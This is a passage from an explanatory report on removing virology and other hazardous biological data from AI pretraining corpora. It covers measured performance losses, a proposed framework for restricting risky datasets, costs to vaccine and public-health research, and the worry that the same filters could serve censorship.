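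| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

The labels were good but needed some corrections. When the team matched viruses to official control lists, they added nine entries by hand and removed one false match. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. Such corrections are feasible for a catalogue of viruses, but not for millions of web domains.

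The exclusions mainly affected predictions of viral proteins. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest exclusion raised the error on these proteins by 0.102 nats (a standard unit of prediction error). The broadest removed 42 times as many entries but raised the error by 0.161 nats, only 1.6 times as much. At every model size, the error on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats, even when the team also removed 1.9 million entries from other organisms.

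But the losses behind this average were uneven. When the team excluded all viruses from the training data of their largest model, a single viral family accounted for about 78% of the lost accuracy in predicting sequences. The unfiltered models had learned that family best, so it had the most accuracy to lose. It was also the only family with a clear loss in predicting the effects of mutations. An exclusion can therefore look effective overall while hardly changing what a model can do with most of the removed families. Further training on the removed sequences also restored the lost performance at low cost.

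A species label is useful because it describes the sequence itself, whereas a journal's name indicates only roughly what a paper contains. A sequence is also harder to paraphrase than a method, although related proteins can carry some of the same information. But filtering by accurate labels can still remove mostly harmless data. Most viral proteins are harmless, and excluding them makes a model less useful for designing vaccines and antiviral drugs.

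### Restricting data before it spreads

Another approach is to limit access to hazardous data at its source, so that developers don't have to find every copy. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* describes a framework proposed in February 2026 and endorsed by more than 100 researchers. The framework would leave most biological data open and restrict only the narrow set that materially increases the potential for misuse, such as datasets linking a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour. Legitimate researchers could still get access, under controls like those for sensitive health records, and governments would regularly review the restrictions.

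Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that developers have no expert guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess and exclude all viral data. An agreed narrow band of risky data would let them keep more viral data. It would also address a weakness of voluntary exclusion, which is that anyone can download the excluded data and train a released model on it.

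Maiwald and colleagues found that their models relied mainly on each viral family's own data. This is some evidence that restricting data could work, though mainly for the families the restrictions cover.

The proposal offers less help with text. Access controls cannot recall data already on the open web, so they are most useful for data that nobody has released yet. According to Pannu, the concern is with specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf chatbots. A table of measurements is also easier to restrict than a finding, which other people can describe in their own words once a paper is out.

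### Vaccines, public health and uneven losses

Virology knowledge that could help an attacker can also help someone develop a vaccine. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. A biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology gets the same weakened model as everyone else, unless the developer trains a second one.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues found a notable loss on benign tests. Supporters of filtering can fairly cite this as evidence that general knowledge survives, but it is weak evidence about research knowledge. A model could answer MMLU's student-level biology questions well after losing much of what a virologist needs. The results also apply only to filtering with classifiers. No published experiment has excluded all specialist sources and then tested a model on medicine or public health, but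 a loss there seems very likely.

The main experiment by Roland and colleagues comes fairly close to source exclusion. Its virology papers all came from one biomedical repository, and four of the five filtered models were trained without those papers but with a large collection of educational web pages. On average, the filtered models were worse than an unfiltered one at predicting text on the specialist subjects they had missed, and nearly as good on general text. But the researchers removed only the repository's virology papers, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer drops the entire repository. They also tested the models on papers from the same repository, where leaving it out should have the greatest effect.

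A developer could offer different models to different users and reserve the full version for vetted researchers. Roland and colleagues estimate that training five separately filtered models takes five times as much computing as training one. Their removable modules are meant to provide the same choice of models from a single training run. A vaccine researcher could also put the relevant papers in a filtered model's prompt. This worked in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but it would also work for an attacker who has the papers.

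One field can also suffer a severe loss even when the average loss is small. Suppose the invented corpus has 200,000 benign virology papers and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of them. Virology loses 60,000 papers, while the corpus as a whole still loses about 0.1% of its benign documents. Excluding all specialist sources would spread the loss more evenly across fields but make it far larger, since cardiology and botany would lose their journals as well.

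Replacing the removed documents with harmless biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did, should help with neighbouring subjects, but it cannot restore knowledge that appears only in the removed papers. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt chemistry and biology, which is a good reason to test those fields separately. A developer could also report results for virology, immunology and public health, where a loss would show up long before it affected a general science score.

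### Tools that censors could use

Filtering methods work on any subject, so a government or company could use them to keep information about history or politics out of a model. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about alignment methods generally. They note that keyword and domain blocking can easily remove particular facts or events. Removing broader ideas and viewpoints with classifiers takes more skill but is becoming easier, and they cite Chen and colleagues' experiment as an example. A model cannot state information that was missing from its training data unless someone adds that information through later training or the prompt.

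They also give evidence that this already happens. They cite a 2024 newspaper report that Chinese AI companies remove politically sensitive material and compile lists of forbidden keywords. State media have built approved datasets for training. A Western developer that filters nothing can still end up with a model that is censored in Chinese, because censors have shaped much of the Chinese text on the web.

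The objection does not show that biology filters should not be built, and Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. Censors already have keyword lists and domain blocklists, so a developer who avoids using them for biology does little to hinder censorship. Also, only groups with the money and expertise to train a model from scratch can misuse pretraining filters. The worry is more serious for good classifiers, because published research on them could make subtler censorship easier.

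Ball and Hackemann call for better auditing, and source lists are easier to audit than classifiers. Anyone who sees a list of excluded domains can check whether it includes newspapers or political sites, while a classifier's decisions are much harder to inspect from outside. An attacker would learn nothing useful from a published list of all specialist journals, but excluding them all would do the most harm to benign science. Excluding only the few sources densest in biothreat text would spare far more science, but an attacker could use that list to find them, so a developer would have to show it to trusted auditors in private.
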